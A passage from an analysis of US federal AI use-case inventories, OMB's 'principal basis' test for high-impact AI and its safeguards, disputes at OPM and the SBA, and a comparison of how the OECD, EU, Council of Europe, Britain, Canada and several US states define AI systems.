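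Both 2024 figures come from OMB. It released the first in December 2024, when FedScoop reported 1,757 uses from 37 agencies. *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025), written by the federal chief information officer, still gave similar totals on 15 January 2025. OMB kept adding submissions as they arrived, and by 23 January it had 2,133 uses from 41 agencies.

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* calculated its 105% increase from the first count for 2024. The updated count gives an increase of 69% and is the better baseline, because OMB last updated the 2025 inventory in mid-April 2026, months after most agencies had published their lists. Comparing that inventory with the first count for 2024 makes that year's late submissions look like growth. The two baselines are easy to confuse. CDO Magazine's *Federal Agencies Report 3600+ AI Use Cases as Adoption Accelerates*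 (2026) used the updated figure but still described the 2025 total as more than double.

Sources also differ on how many agencies the 2025 inventory covers. Government Executive gives 56 "submitting agencies", while Brookings counts 41 that documented individual uses. The larger number probably includes agencies that sent OMB a submission without any individual entries. For example, an agency whose only AI is common office software can certify it by category under OMB's rules, without adding to the 3,611 individual entries.

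The number of reporting agencies was 41 in both 2024 and 2025, but the agencies were not all the same. Brookings found nine that reported uses for the first time in 2025. An agency may have been using AI before its first report. The SBA, for example, had 21 uses on its internal list the year before it published anything.

Even with a complete set of reports, the total would depend on how agencies divide their AI into use cases. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, analyzed the 2024 inventory and concluded that the total was likely inflated because agencies often confused AI systems with use cases. It cited an AI-assisted word processor that the Energy Department had listed three times. It also estimated that the Justice Department's 240 entries supported only about 100 to 110 distinct uses. However, OMB counts scenarios, not products, so the Energy Department's three entries may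 have been correct if it used the word processor in three different scenarios.

GAO found the opposite problem at the IRS, which had combined separate uses or tools in single entries. One entry covered a model that the agency had built to select tax returns for research audits. Two other business units had since begun using the model to select returns for audits of suspected noncompliance. GAO wanted separate entries because the risks could differ, but IRS officials refused, saying that all three uses had a similar goal. Another entry combined a tool that translates computer code with a chatbot that answers questions about code, although the two operate independently. IRS officials argued that both belonged to the same scenario.

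If an agency splits its entries, the government appears to use more AI even though no tools have been added. Merging entries can be worse for oversight, because an official who sees one entry for a model that three offices use may assess the risk only once, for the purpose the entry describes.

Brookings found that the inventories also omit AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, so the 3,611 uses don't include it.

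## Which listed systems must meet safeguards?

Whether a listed use must meet safeguards depends on whether the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects. Officials, auditors and researchers disagree about what that phrase covers.

### How the test changed in 2025

The 2025 change was smaller than Brookings's description suggests. Brookings describes a move from AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome to AI that is the principal basis for it, but both phrases were already in the 2024 rules. OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) required agencies to consider whether an AI's output served as a principal basis for a decision or action. It used the looser phrase, "control or significantly influence", to determine which uses agencies had to presume were risky.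 If AI would significantly influence the outcome of a listed activity, such as deciding who gets a benefit, the agency had to apply the safeguards unless its chief AI officer determined that the use did not meet the definition.

In M-25-21, OMB kept the principal-basis test and also made it a condition of the presumption. Agencies now presume that a use is high-impact if it belongs to a listed category and its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action. This is circular, because officials must judge whether the output is a principal basis before they know whether the presumption applies. A presumption is useful because it applies before anyone has answered that kind of question. An official who thinks a fraud model merely informs investigators could conclude that there is no presumption to rebut, and so write nothing down.

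OMB also made the presumption easier to rebut. In 2024, only the chief AI officer could rebut it, after a documented risk assessment of the particular system and its context. The officer had to report the decision to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it was still valid. Under M-25-21, any "appropriate agency official" can rebut the presumption by sending written documentation to the chief AI officer, who passes it to OMB on request. (This doesn't match a table at the end of M-25-21, under which agencies report these determinations to OMB every year.) The chief AI officer can overrule the official at any time.

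The test is open to interpretation. OMB refers to "a" principal basis, so an output can qualify even if the official also relies on other evidence, and OMB says AI can be high-impact with or without human oversight. But it also says in a footnote that AI can be part of a decision process in a sensitive area without being high-impact, if its output is not a principal basis for the decision. OMB does not suggest a way to measure this, such as how often officials depart from the AI's recommendations. It recognises in the same memorandum that AI creates risks even when it "merely informs" a decision, but it does not require the safeguards for AI that only informs decisions.

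The effects that count when deciding whether a system must meet safeguards include those on rights, safety, government services, privacy, education, housing, insurance, credit, employment, critical infrastructure and strategic assets such as classified information. Most of the disputes are about how much the AI contributed to an effect rather than whether the effect is serious enough.

### What OMB presumes to be high-impact

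M-25-21 has 15 categories of presumed high-impact use, which fall into seven broad areas:

| Area | Presumed high-impact uses |
|---|---|
| Physical safety | Safety-critical functions of infrastructure, emergency services, food safety and traffic control; movements of robots, vehicles or machinery that could seriously injure people; attack or active defence that could do so; work with hazardous chemicals or biological agents; design, construction and testing of equipment or structures whose failure would be dangerous |
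| Health care | Medical functions of devices; diagnosis, patient risk assessment and treatment; allocation of care under public insurance; control of insurance costs and underwriting |
| Policing and security | Risk assessments of individuals; identification of suspects; crime forecasts; biometric identification; social media monitoring; digital forensics; location tracking; decisions on bail, sentencing and parole; control of access to government buildings |
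| Borders and trade | Risk assessments of foreign nationals seeking entry; enforcement of sanctions and of controls on exports, investment and shipping |
| Benefits and services | Applications for critical services, loans and public housing; continued eligibility; access to online benefit systems; fraud detection; penalties |
| Federal employment | Applicant screening, hiring, pay, promotion, performance management, reasonable accommodation, discipline and dismissal; reassignment of workers |
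| Speech and translation | Blocking or limiting the reach of protected speech; translation that is legally binding or that directly informs an agency decision |

The list is not exhaustive, so an agency can label a use high-impact even if it falls outside every category. The entry on translation is hard to reconcile with the general test. OMB includes translation for conversations that directly inform a decision, but many agencies argue that their AI is not a principal basis for a decision because it only informs it.

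### What the label requires

For each high-impact use, an agency must adopt seven minimum risk management practices:

1. It tests the AI before deployment, in a way that reflects real use. If it can't see a vendor's code or model, it can query the service and study the outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results.
2. It writes an impact assessment covering the AI's purpose, expected benefits, data, costs and potential effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the AI reviews the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk signs it.
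3. It monitors the AI for harm and for changes in how the system works or how people use it, with periodic human review where feasible.
4. It trains the people who operate the AI to interpret its output and act on it.
5. It provides suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe.
6. It gives people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. An existing appeals process can serve.
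7. It gives users and the public a way to comment on the AI, where appropriate.

Some of the 2024 requirements are missing from this list. Under M-24-10, agencies had to notify people who interacted with a service if its AI was likely to affect them. They also had to repeat their real-world testing at least once a year, and OMB told them not to use AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks.

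An agency can also lawfully skip some or all of the practices for a high-impact use. The chief AI officer may waive a practice if it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them. The agency must still apply the practices to a pilot where practicable and, where possible, let people opt in or out. The exemptions in M-24-10 were narrower, covering AI that an agency used solely to evaluate a possible purchase or to carry out the required tests.

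### How many uses have the label

Agencies flagged 351 uses as rights-impacting or safety-impacting in 2024 (16.5% of the inventory). In 2025 they labeled 445 uses as high-impact (12.3%). The number of uses with these labels grew by about a quarter, while the inventory grew by 69%.

Much of the growth came from entries that would rarely have qualified under either test, so the lower share in 2025 does not show that agencies became more lenient. NASA accounts for about 400 of the added entries but has only one high-impact use. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be 13.9%, which would close more than a third of the gap with 2024.

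A better way to look for leniency is to follow the same uses from one year to the next. Brookings matched more than 1,000 of them by agency and name. Of those with a risk label in 2024, 175 kept it and 32 lost it. Agencies justified more than half of the 32 downgrades by saying the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine of the 32 were law-enforcement tools at the Justice Department. The downgrades include machine learning that sorts threats by priority at FBI field offices. Eight other matched uses gained a label for the first time, including tools for health care billing and diagnosis.

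Most of the labels remained after the change of administration, at least among the uses Brookings could follow. The other 144 uses flagged in 2024 have no match in the comparison. Agencies may have retired, merged or renamed them. If an agency renamed a use while removing its label, Brookings would not have counted it as a downgrade.

Agencies presumed another 110 uses to be high-impact, then decided they were not. Including those uses would have made the 2025 share 15.4%, close to the 2024 figure. Chief AI officers could also rebut the presumption in 2024, so the new wording may not explain all 110.

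The rate also varies enormously between agencies, according to *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an online register built from OMB's data:

| Agency | High-impact uses | All listed uses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 215 | 367 | 59% |
| Justice | 114 | 314 | 36% |
| Social Security Administration | 9 | 33 | 27% |
| Homeland Security | 55 | 238 | 23% |
| Energy | 29 | 340 | 9% |
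| Health and Human Services | 2 | 447 | 0.4% |
| NASA | 1 | 425 | 0.2% |

Veterans Affairs, Justice and Homeland Security account for 86% of all high-impact uses. Some of the variation between agencies reflects what they do, since Veterans Affairs runs hospitals and the Justice Department investigates crimes. Most of NASA's AI is still in research. The agency told FedScoop that it had assessed three potentially high-impact uses and decided that none met the criteria.

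The figure for Health and Human Services is harder to explain. Brookings found that 89 of the department's uses support health and medical services, so at least 87 lack the label. Many may help with research, grants or paperwork rather than treatment. But the department may also be reading "principal basis" more strictly than Veterans Affairs does, and the totals alone aren't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

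FedScoop found that several agencies edited their inventories around 3 April 2026, the deadline for adopting the minimum practices, and that some removed high-impact labels. Those agencies may have looked at the uses more carefully as the deadline approached, or they may have wanted to avoid adopting the practices. Finding out which would require reading their written justifications.

### What the missing safeguard information shows

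Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lack some required safeguard information. This is worrying but easy to overstate, because a use would count towards the 85% even if the agency had answered eight of OMB's nine safeguard questions and left one blank.

Other figures use the wrong denominator. *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* calculates that agencies gave no answer about pre-deployment testing for 318 of the 445 high-impact uses, or 71.5%. The figures for the other safeguards are nearly identical. But OMB requires these answers only for fully deployed uses, and the 445 also include uses in other stages. Suppose an agency has seven high-impact uses in development and three in operation, and it answers every question about the three and none about the seven. It has met the reporting requirement, but this method would count it as giving no answer for 70% of its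 high-impact uses.

The same problem affects the register's data on appeals, in which only 16 of 445 high-impact systems have an established appeal process. Agencies reported that a process was in progress for another 78 and not applicable for 34, in some cases because the law rules out an appeal. They left the question blank for 317. Among the 128 systems with an answer, one in eight has an established process. That rate isn't reliable either, because it leaves out deployed systems whose agencies should have answered but didn't. Brookings' figure avoids both problems by starting from deployed systems.

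Agencies had to submit their inventories to OMB in December 2025, more than three months before the deadline for adopting the practices, so an answer of "in progress" was not evidence of a violation. OMB told agencies to update their inventories to show that they had complied, and some added detail around April. OMB last updated its combined file in mid-April, so later additions would appear only on the agencies' own websites.

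Even if agencies answered every question, the public would learn little about how well the safeguards work, because most of the questions are multiple choice. An agency reports whether it tested a system, for example, but the form has no field for the error rate or for what the agency changed as a result.

### AI in federal hiring

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets federal hiring policy, has explained the principal-basis test in much more detail than OMB has. In August its director, Kupor (2026), advised agencies in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* that several common uses of AI are generally not high-impact, including drafting job announcements, checking files before a job offer and analysing completed hiring. The disputed use is helping to evaluate applicants, for instance by screening résumés or summarising candidates.

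Kupor argues that whether an AI's output is a principal basis for a decision depends on what justifies the decision. Suppose a job requires a certain number of accounting credits. The AI points to the relevant lines in an applicant's transcript, and a personnel specialist reads the transcript, counts the credits and rejects the applicant for having too few. In Kupor's view, the AI's output is not a principal basis for the rejection, because the transcript justifies the rejection and the specialist would have reached the same result without the AI. If the specialist just approves a list of rejections that the AI produced, the AI's output is a principal basis, even though a person signed off.

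Kupor applies the same reasoning to AI that scores or ranks candidates. The use is typically not high-impact if an official can trace each score to the agency's scoring plan and the applicant's answers, and can confirm that the plan yields that score. If nobody can review how the AI produced a score, he advises agencies to treat the use as high-impact, even if an official certifies the result. He gives the same advice for cases where an official's written reasons for rejecting someone merely restate the AI's.

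Kupor takes OMB's rules seriously, following the footnote on AI that forms part of a decision process and not treating a human signature as proof of human judgement. Kupor also avoids the circularity in the presumption by telling agencies to presume that résumé screening is high-impact and to document any conclusion that it isn't. Agencies must still protect veterans' preference, accessibility and privacy, keep records that an auditor can check, and let rejected applicants ask for reconsideration.

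There is also a practical case for the advice. In *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, Starr, OPM's chief information officer, argues that agencies were too cautious and often assumed that any AI in hiring was high-impact. Starr points out that an employee who tries AI risks being accused of misusing it, while other people benefit from faster hiring. Federal hiring takes 87 days on average, against a target of 80.

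Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, told FedScoop that the guidance is generally a positive step because it gives agencies clear instructions. But he objected that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome without counting as high-impact. He called applicant evaluation the most striking example, since an AI that assesses candidates and recommends some of them will logically have a large effect on who gets the job. The high-impact label requires the agency to take precautions, but he stressed that it does not forbid a tool, a point Kupor also makes.

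Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings found the test itself too narrow, and the computer scientist Sorelle Friedler had objected to it in April, before OPM's advice. Friedler told FedScoop that the phrase "principal basis" could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. High-impact AI usually informs a person, she said, and it can be very hard to tell whether its output is a principal basis for what that person does. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process at all. But that test would also cover a great deal of minor software, such as a search tool that helps an official find the right regulation, and agencies would have to write impact assessments for tools that pose little risk.

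The conditions in OPM's approach work against its purpose. Kupor wants the deciding official to consider the whole application, not only the AI's summary. An official who does this for every applicant saves some time on finding information but still does most of the reading. One who wants to save more time will come to rely on the summaries, and at some point the AI becomes a principal basis for the decision without anyone changing the software or the written procedure. Kupor anticipates some of this. The advice calls for sampling and quality checks, and its model paperwork commits an agency to think again if audits show that the review isn't working as documented. But once an agency decides that a use is not high-impact, OMB no longer requires the monitoring and independent review that would be most likely to reveal the problem.

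Kupor's reading may also be narrower than OMB's text. Kupor asks whether the official's judgement or the AI's output justified the decision, which comes close to assuming that a decision has only one principal basis. OMB's wording allows for several. A hiring manager who reads the file and is also swayed by the AI's favourable summary might have two. Kupor could reply that the summary is not a basis if the manager would have made the same choice without it. An agency could test this by having a second official review a sample of applications without the AI's output and comparing the decisions.

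The advice does not settle the matter legally. OPM consulted OMB, but Kupor describes the assessments as OPM's views, not official OMB determinations. M-25-21 prevails over the advice if they conflict, and each agency remains responsible for its own decisions.

### Fraud detection at the Small Business Administration

The pandemic-loan fraud pilot missing from the SBA's late inventory also led to a dispute over whether it was high-impact AI. In September 2026 the agency's inspector general wrote that the pilot fell under OMB's definition. Managers had said that it did not, although the model "would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent", in the inspector general's words, quoted by FedScoop.

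OMB's list supports the inspector general's view, since it includes both loans and the detection of fraudulent use of government services. Managers who disagreed should have given the chief AI officer their reasons in writing. FedScoop does not report that they did, or what their reasons were. The inspector general also found that the SBA had no process for identifying high-impact uses and had not convened its AI governance board, so the managers' view did not come from the kind of review OMB requires.

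They could still have been right if the flags only started inquiries. According to FedScoop, GAO had described an SBA pilot in May as a test of AI's ability to report fraud in certain program data. If this was the same pilot, the agency may have been checking how accurate the flags were without acting on them. In that case, it would not have based any decision about a borrower on them.

That argument becomes weaker once the agency acts on the results. The SBA's January fraud-prevention contract was a $300,000 deal with the data-analysis company Palantir, and in July the SBA announced that it was expanding its work with the company. By then the agency had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers tied to $10 billion in suspected pandemic fraud, according to *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud* (Smith, 2026). That total shows how much could depend on flags from the pilot,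 but it covers the wider crackdown, and there is no public evidence of how many suspensions, if any, began with such a flag.

Kupor's reasoning about hiring helps with part of this dispute. If an investigator opens a flagged loan file and finds invented payroll records, those records justify the suspension, but if the agency suspends borrowers because the model flagged them, the justification is the flag itself. The reasoning is less helpful for deciding whom to investigate. If an investigator reads only flagged files, the model's flags determine who is investigated, however carefully the investigator reads. The FBI's threat-sorting tools raise the same problem, because an analyst may assess every threat near the top of the list soundly and never reach the ones at the bottom.

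OMB does not define "decision or action" in M-25-21, so it is unclear whether choosing a loan for investigation counts as one. It is also unclear whether being investigated is a significant enough effect. The inspector general and the managers could therefore agree on what the model does but disagree on whether it is high-impact.

Even a high-impact pilot is exempt from the minimum practices if it is small and temporary and the chief AI officer has certified it, so the managers might not have needed to win the argument. FedScoop mentions no such certification, and the SBA would have found it harder to justify one after expanding the work. The SBA has agreed to all six of the inspector general's recommendations, but FedScoop does not report that the agency has changed its position on the pilot.

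## How do definitions of an AI system differ between jurisdictions?

The dispute over the Small Business Administration's fraud pilot was about whether the model's use was high-impact. Neither side is reported to have doubted that the model was AI. People often confuse these two questions, for instance by arguing that a tool isn't AI because an official makes the final decision, but a fraud model is the same software whether or not an investigator uses its output.

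Legal texts in other jurisdictions must also specify what technology counts and how large a part it must play in a decision, but they differ in which of these they treat more strictly. European texts exclude most ordinary software at the start. Britain and Canada include much more of it and then consider how it affects people.

### The OECD definition

The most widely copied definition comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies. Its members agreed the first version in 2019 as part of a non-binding recommendation on AI, and revised it in November 2023. Under the revised version, an AI system is a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, and can influence physical or virtual environments. The system may have "explicit or implicit objectives", whereas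 the 2019 version referred to objectives defined by people.

The important words in the OECD's definition are "infers" and "how". A tax calculator turns an input into an output, but a programmer specified exactly how. A model trained on old tax returns to select which ones to audit gets its method from the data. However, the OECD's text does not explicitly exclude rules written by people, and later texts that borrowed the definition have had to address them.

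The OECD's explanatory memorandum (2024) says the definition is meant to identify AI systems for the purposes of the recommendation, and that lawmakers may need further criteria to narrow it for a particular use. The definition doesn't test how much a decision depends on the system, so a government that copies it has settled only what counts as an AI system.

### What the EU leaves out

Article 3(1) of the EU's AI Act, which applies to public authorities as well as companies, closely follows the OECD definition. It adds that the system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) treat autonomy as a requirement and adaptiveness as optional, so a model that stops learning before an agency starts using it can still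 be AI. The autonomy requirement excludes very little, because a system meets it if it can produce an output that nobody specified exactly, even if a person has to type in every input.

The Commission says that "infers how" refers to the phase in which developers build a system. OMB leaves open whether a system counts as AI if an analyst fits a scoring sheet to past cases and a programmer later types the points into ordinary code. Under the Commission's reading, how the analyst derived the points matters, so retyping them would probably not take the system outside the definition.

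Under the EU AI Act, inference covers both machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches. The latter include expert systems, which draw conclusions by applying a reasoning program to facts and rules that specialists wrote down. The European Commission gives early medical diagnosis programs as an example. But recital 12, in the act's explanatory preamble, excludes systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", even though the rules in an expert system also usually come solely from people.

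The Commission tries to separate reasoning over encoded knowledge from "basic data processing", which follows fixed instructions without learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. A database query that finds last month's customers is basic data processing. Software that a benefits ministry uses to chain together several thousand rules drawn from its legislation is much harder to classify. Data Protection Report's *The Commission's guidelines on AI systems* (2025), a commentary on a law firm's blog, argues that the examples follow no obvious logic and that the guidelines magnify a contradiction already in the recital.

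The dispute is sharper over logistic regression, a statistical method that agencies have used for decades to score risks. It weights each fact about a case, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. The Commission lists fraud detection trained on labeled transactions as an example of AI, but a few pages later it excludes systems used to improve or speed up "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". It suggests that long-established use may indicate that a system only does basic data processing. It also excludes systems whose performance a basic statistical learning rule could match, such as one that predicts tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

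When the guidelines first appeared in February 2025, *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression. *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), argued instead that the exclusion covers regression only where it makes a computation more efficient. The Commission contrasts such uses with systems that adjust their "decision making models", and a regression that helps decide who gets a benefit belongs to the second group. ICCL also objected that a method's age should be irrelevant.

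ICCL's reading fits the act better, because it would be odd for the Commission to name trained fraud detection as AI and then exclude one of the most common ways of building it. Still, an agency that wanted to exclude its fraud score could quote the passage on regression. When the Commission formally adopted the guidelines in July 2025, it kept the wording that ICCL had criticised. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

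US federal inventories treat both of these borderline cases the other way. They count a simple regression as AI, because OMB considers no system too simple to qualify, but exclude an expert system that runs only on human-written rules. The EU definition is therefore broader than the American one for expert systems and possibly narrower for simple statistics, so officials can't assume that a tool listed as AI in one jurisdiction would count in the other.

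In the EU, meeting the definition of an AI system has few consequences by itself. The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the AI Act, because the duties depend on separate risk categories.

### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty takes its definition almost word for word from the OECD (Council of Europe, 2024). The drafters wanted governments to share terminology, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). The report contrasts AI with simpler software that runs on rules defined solely by people. Countries may make the definition more precise in their own law, but they may not limit its scope.

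The treaty covers systems used by public authorities, or by private contractors acting on their behalf, that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. It excludes national defence and does not require countries to apply it to the protection of national security. Research is exempt until the system becomes available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with rights. A trial that stopped people's benefits could therefore fall under the treaty even if the agency called it research.

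People must receive enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by" an AI system. This test probably covers more decisions than the American principal-basis test. An official who reads a job applicant's file after seeing an AI summary could satisfy the US personnel office by giving reasons that come entirely from the file. The official would find it much harder to deny that the summary had informed the decision, although lawyers could argue about whether it had done so "substantially".

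The *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, and the Dutch government's Treaty Database lists only one, by the EU in May 2026. The United States, Britain and Canada have signed the treaty but not ratified it.

### Britain and Canada

Britain's central government publishes records of "algorithmic tools" under its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) applies the term to any software or equipment that relies on "complex algorithms" to deal with a particular problem. The term deliberately covers more than AI. The policy does not say how complex an algorithm must be, but earlier guidance, the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* (2023), says that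 how a tool is used usually matters more than how complex it is. The guidance gives the example of a fictional council program that assigns children to secondary schools by applying published admissions criteria.

A department must publish a record of a tool, whether in a pilot or in full use, if it deals directly with the public or has a "significant influence" on a decision-making process with public effect. Significant influence includes meaningfully assisting a decision, for example by scoring cases or sorting them for attention. Whether software needs a record can therefore depend on how an office uses it. A program that turns handwriting into text needs no record if archivists use it on old documents, but it may need one if a department uses it on application forms, because it might misread some people's handwriting more often than others'.

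The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's 2026 record, *DESNZ: Warm Homes: Local Grant*, shows how far this departs from an inventory of AI. It describes an online checker that tells households whether they qualify for help with insulation and other improvements. The checker has no learned model and uses rules written by people, including an income limit of £36,000 for some applicants and a requirement that the home have a poor energy rating. Members of the public submit about 2,000 referral requests a month through it.

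The department discloses that the checker will sometimes tell eligible people that they are ineligible. The department left out some of the ways to qualify to reduce the number of questions. People who disagree with the result can contact their local council, but the department acknowledges that some will not and may miss out on a grant. A US agency would not have to list an equivalent tool in its AI inventory, however many people the tool wrongly turned away.

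Canada's rules are at least as broad. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says that the directive can apply to anything from deterministic rules-based systems to advanced AI. The system must replace or assist the judgement of an official making an administrative decision, meaning one that directly affects a client's rights, interests or privileges. Showing an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary during that process counts as assisting.

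Canada's directive used to apply to systems that "recommend or make" an administrative decision. The Government of Canada's *Key issues, policy recommendations, and amendments*, prepared for the directive's third review, proposed replacing "recommend" with "support". Officials explained that people were confused about when a system fell under the directive, and that the word obscured an intention to include any system that influenced the decision-making process. The US personnel office had a similar difficulty with "principal basis" and responded by explaining when an AI's influence is small enough to fall outside the rules.

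Canada's directive also covers only systems that a department developed after 1 April 2020 and uses in production, according to a summary by the Government of Canada (2024). An old fraud model could therefore fall outside the directive because of its date, even though its technology and influence on decisions would qualify. For systems within scope, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires the department to complete an impact assessment before production and publish the results. The department must also review the assessment when the system's functions or scope change.

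### California, Colorado and Texas

California uses different definitions for different purposes. A 2024 law, Assembly Bill 2885, gave the state's codes a general definition of AI that resembles the OECD's. The state's inventory depends on Assembly Bill 302 of 2023, which covers high-risk "automated decision systems". Such a system must derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and issue a "simplified output" such as a score, classification or recommendation. It must also "assist or replace" human discretion and materially affect people. It counts as high-risk only if it contributes to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

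Because this definition covers both the technology and its role in a decision in one sentence, readers can easily miss how many conditions a system has to meet. A hand-written rule that applies a fixed income limit may fall outside the definition because it does not derive from any of the listed techniques, or because the limit leaves no discretion for the software to assist or replace.

In 2025, Texas passed House Bill 149, a general AI law with a definition close to the OECD's, and Senate Bill 1964, which covers government agencies. Senate Bill 1964 creates a "heightened scrutiny" category for systems intended to make consequential decisions autonomously or to be a "controlling factor" in them. An AI output is a controlling factor if it is the principal basis for the decision or could alter the outcome.

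Unlike OMB, Texas also defines "principal basis". An output is the principal basis when an agency uses it without human review or without meaningful human consideration. That test would be narrow by itself, but many AI systems could alter an outcome even when an official carefully reviews their output. The law narrows the category further by excluding systems for preparatory and narrow procedural tasks. An agency could argue that a fraud score is preparatory because an investigator makes the actual assessment afterwards.

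Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 combined OECD-style wording with a test of whether a system makes a consequential decision or is a "substantial factor" in one. A factor was substantial if it assisted in making the decision and could alter the outcome. The act was aimed at those "doing business" in the state, so it is a doubtful guide to agencies' duties to the public. Lawmakers postponed its start to 30 June 2026 while debate continued over how to narrow it. The act is more useful as an example of how a legislature can define influence than as a statement of current duties.

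| Text | Technology that counts | Part it must play |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Systems that infer how to generate outputs | No test |
| EU AI Act | Much the same, with some autonomy | No test in the definition; duties depend on risk |
| Council of Europe | Much the same as the OECD | Potential to interfere with rights; a right to contest decisions it "substantially informed" |
| UK standard | Tools using "complex algorithms", whether AI or not | "Significant influence" on a decision process, or direct contact with the public |
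| Canadian directive | Automated systems, including fixed rules | Assists or replaces judgement in an administrative decision |
| California's inventory law | Processes derived from machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI | Assists or replaces discretion in a significant decision |
| Colorado's 2024 act | Much the same as the OECD | "Substantial factor" in a consequential decision |
| Texas, Senate Bill 1964 | Much the same as the OECD | "Controlling factor" in a consequential decision |
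| US federal rules | Section 238(g), without systems defined only by human rules | None for listing; "principal basis" for safeguards |

### Four systems under each text

Suppose a benefits agency runs four pieces of software. The first is a rule, written by a programmer, that rejects applicants whose income exceeds a limit. The second is a logistic regression that scores claims for fraud so that investigators can start with the highest. The third is a robotic process automation script that copies claims from a web form into the payment system. The fourth is a language-model agent that investigates suspicious claims, writes to claimants and puts payments on hold.

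The table gives the most likely result under each text. The OECD result reflects only the definition of AI, while the others also reflect the system's role in decisions. The federal row covers listing, not safeguards.

| Text | Eligibility rule | Fraud score | Copying script | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Probably out | In | Out | In |
| EU AI Act, definition only | Out | Disputed, probably in | Out | In |
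| Council of Europe | Out | In | Out | In |
| UK standard | In | In | Probably out | In |
| Canadian directive | In | In | Out | In |
| California's inventory law | Probably out | In | Out | Probably in |
| Colorado's 2024 test | Out | In if it could alter the outcome | Out | In |
| Texas, Senate Bill 1964 | Out | Unclear | Out | In |
| US federal inventory | Out | In | Out | In |

The texts differ most clearly on the eligibility rule. Only the British and Canadian texts clearly include it. The others exclude it because of how it was made, even though it may reject more people than the other three systems combined and no official has to review the applications it rejects.

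The fraud score counts as AI almost everywhere, but the duties that apply to it depend on how investigators use it. If they read every claim and the score only changes the order, a claimant near the top may still wait longer for payment and face more questions. Britain expressly includes tools that score or sort cases. Canada's guide covers a score shown to an officer if the officer is making an administrative decision, but a department might argue that choosing whom to investigate is not one. In Texas, the result could depend on whether the investigation counts as the assessment and the score as only preparation for it.

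The copying script is easy to classify while it only copies. If a programmer adds a line that rejects any claim with a blank field, the script starts to make eligibility decisions. It would then probably fall under Canada's directive, but it would still not be AI under the US federal or EU definitions. If the agency instead replaces the script with a language-model agent that does the same copying, the agent is AI under the US federal and EU definitions, but it remains outside the scope of Canada's directive unless it assists somebody's judgement.

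None of the nine texts clearly excludes the agent as a technology. A language model learns from data how to produce its outputs, and holding a payment plainly affects the claimant. California's wording fits the agent least well, because it describes a system that issues a simplified output for somebody to use, whereas the agent may act without showing anyone a score. But the law's list of outputs is not exhaustive, and choosing which payments to hold is a kind of classification.

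Whether Britain requires a record of an AI agent depends on what the agent does. An agent that tidies an agency's internal files is AI under the OECD definition, but it would generally need no record in Britain, where the policy excludes an internal helpdesk chatbot and civil servants' ad hoc use of assistants to summarise meetings. A definition broad enough to include systems that follow simple rules can therefore still exclude much advanced AI.

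### Technique or function?

Scholars disagree about whether the law should define AI systems by how they work or by what they do. Casey and Lemley, in *You Might Be a Robot* (2020), doubt that a correct definition of robots or AI exists, because the technologies are too varied and change too fast. They advise legislators to regulate behaviour ("verbs, not nouns") where possible. For example, a law on terminating benefits by computer would apply whether the computer used a neural network or a spreadsheet.

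In *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems* (2022), Richardson argues that existing definitions of these systems poorly describe how government agencies use them and what effects they have, which lets harmful systems escape scrutiny. She proposes a definition that covers almost any computational tool that automates, aids or replaces government decisions.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known case for this position. From the mid-2010s, the government averaged people's annual income from tax records over two-week periods, compared the result with what they had reported, and used the difference to claim that they had been overpaid benefits. This crude method produced false debts for people whose earnings varied during the year. The government pursued hundreds of thousands of people before abandoning the scheme as unlawful. An inventory limited to learned models would not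 have included Robodebt.

Defenders of technique-based definitions can reply that a hand-written rule needs different scrutiny from a learned model. A lawyer who obtains the rule can read it and say whether it matches the statute, but nobody can find out whether a learned model treats people fairly just by reading its weights. The agency has to test the model on data and keep testing it as the population changes. Many AI safeguards, such as monitoring for changes in performance, make most sense for learned models. This is a good argument for giving the two kinds of system different safeguards, but it is less convincing as a reason for leaving rules off a public list, because nobody can read a rule without knowing it exists.

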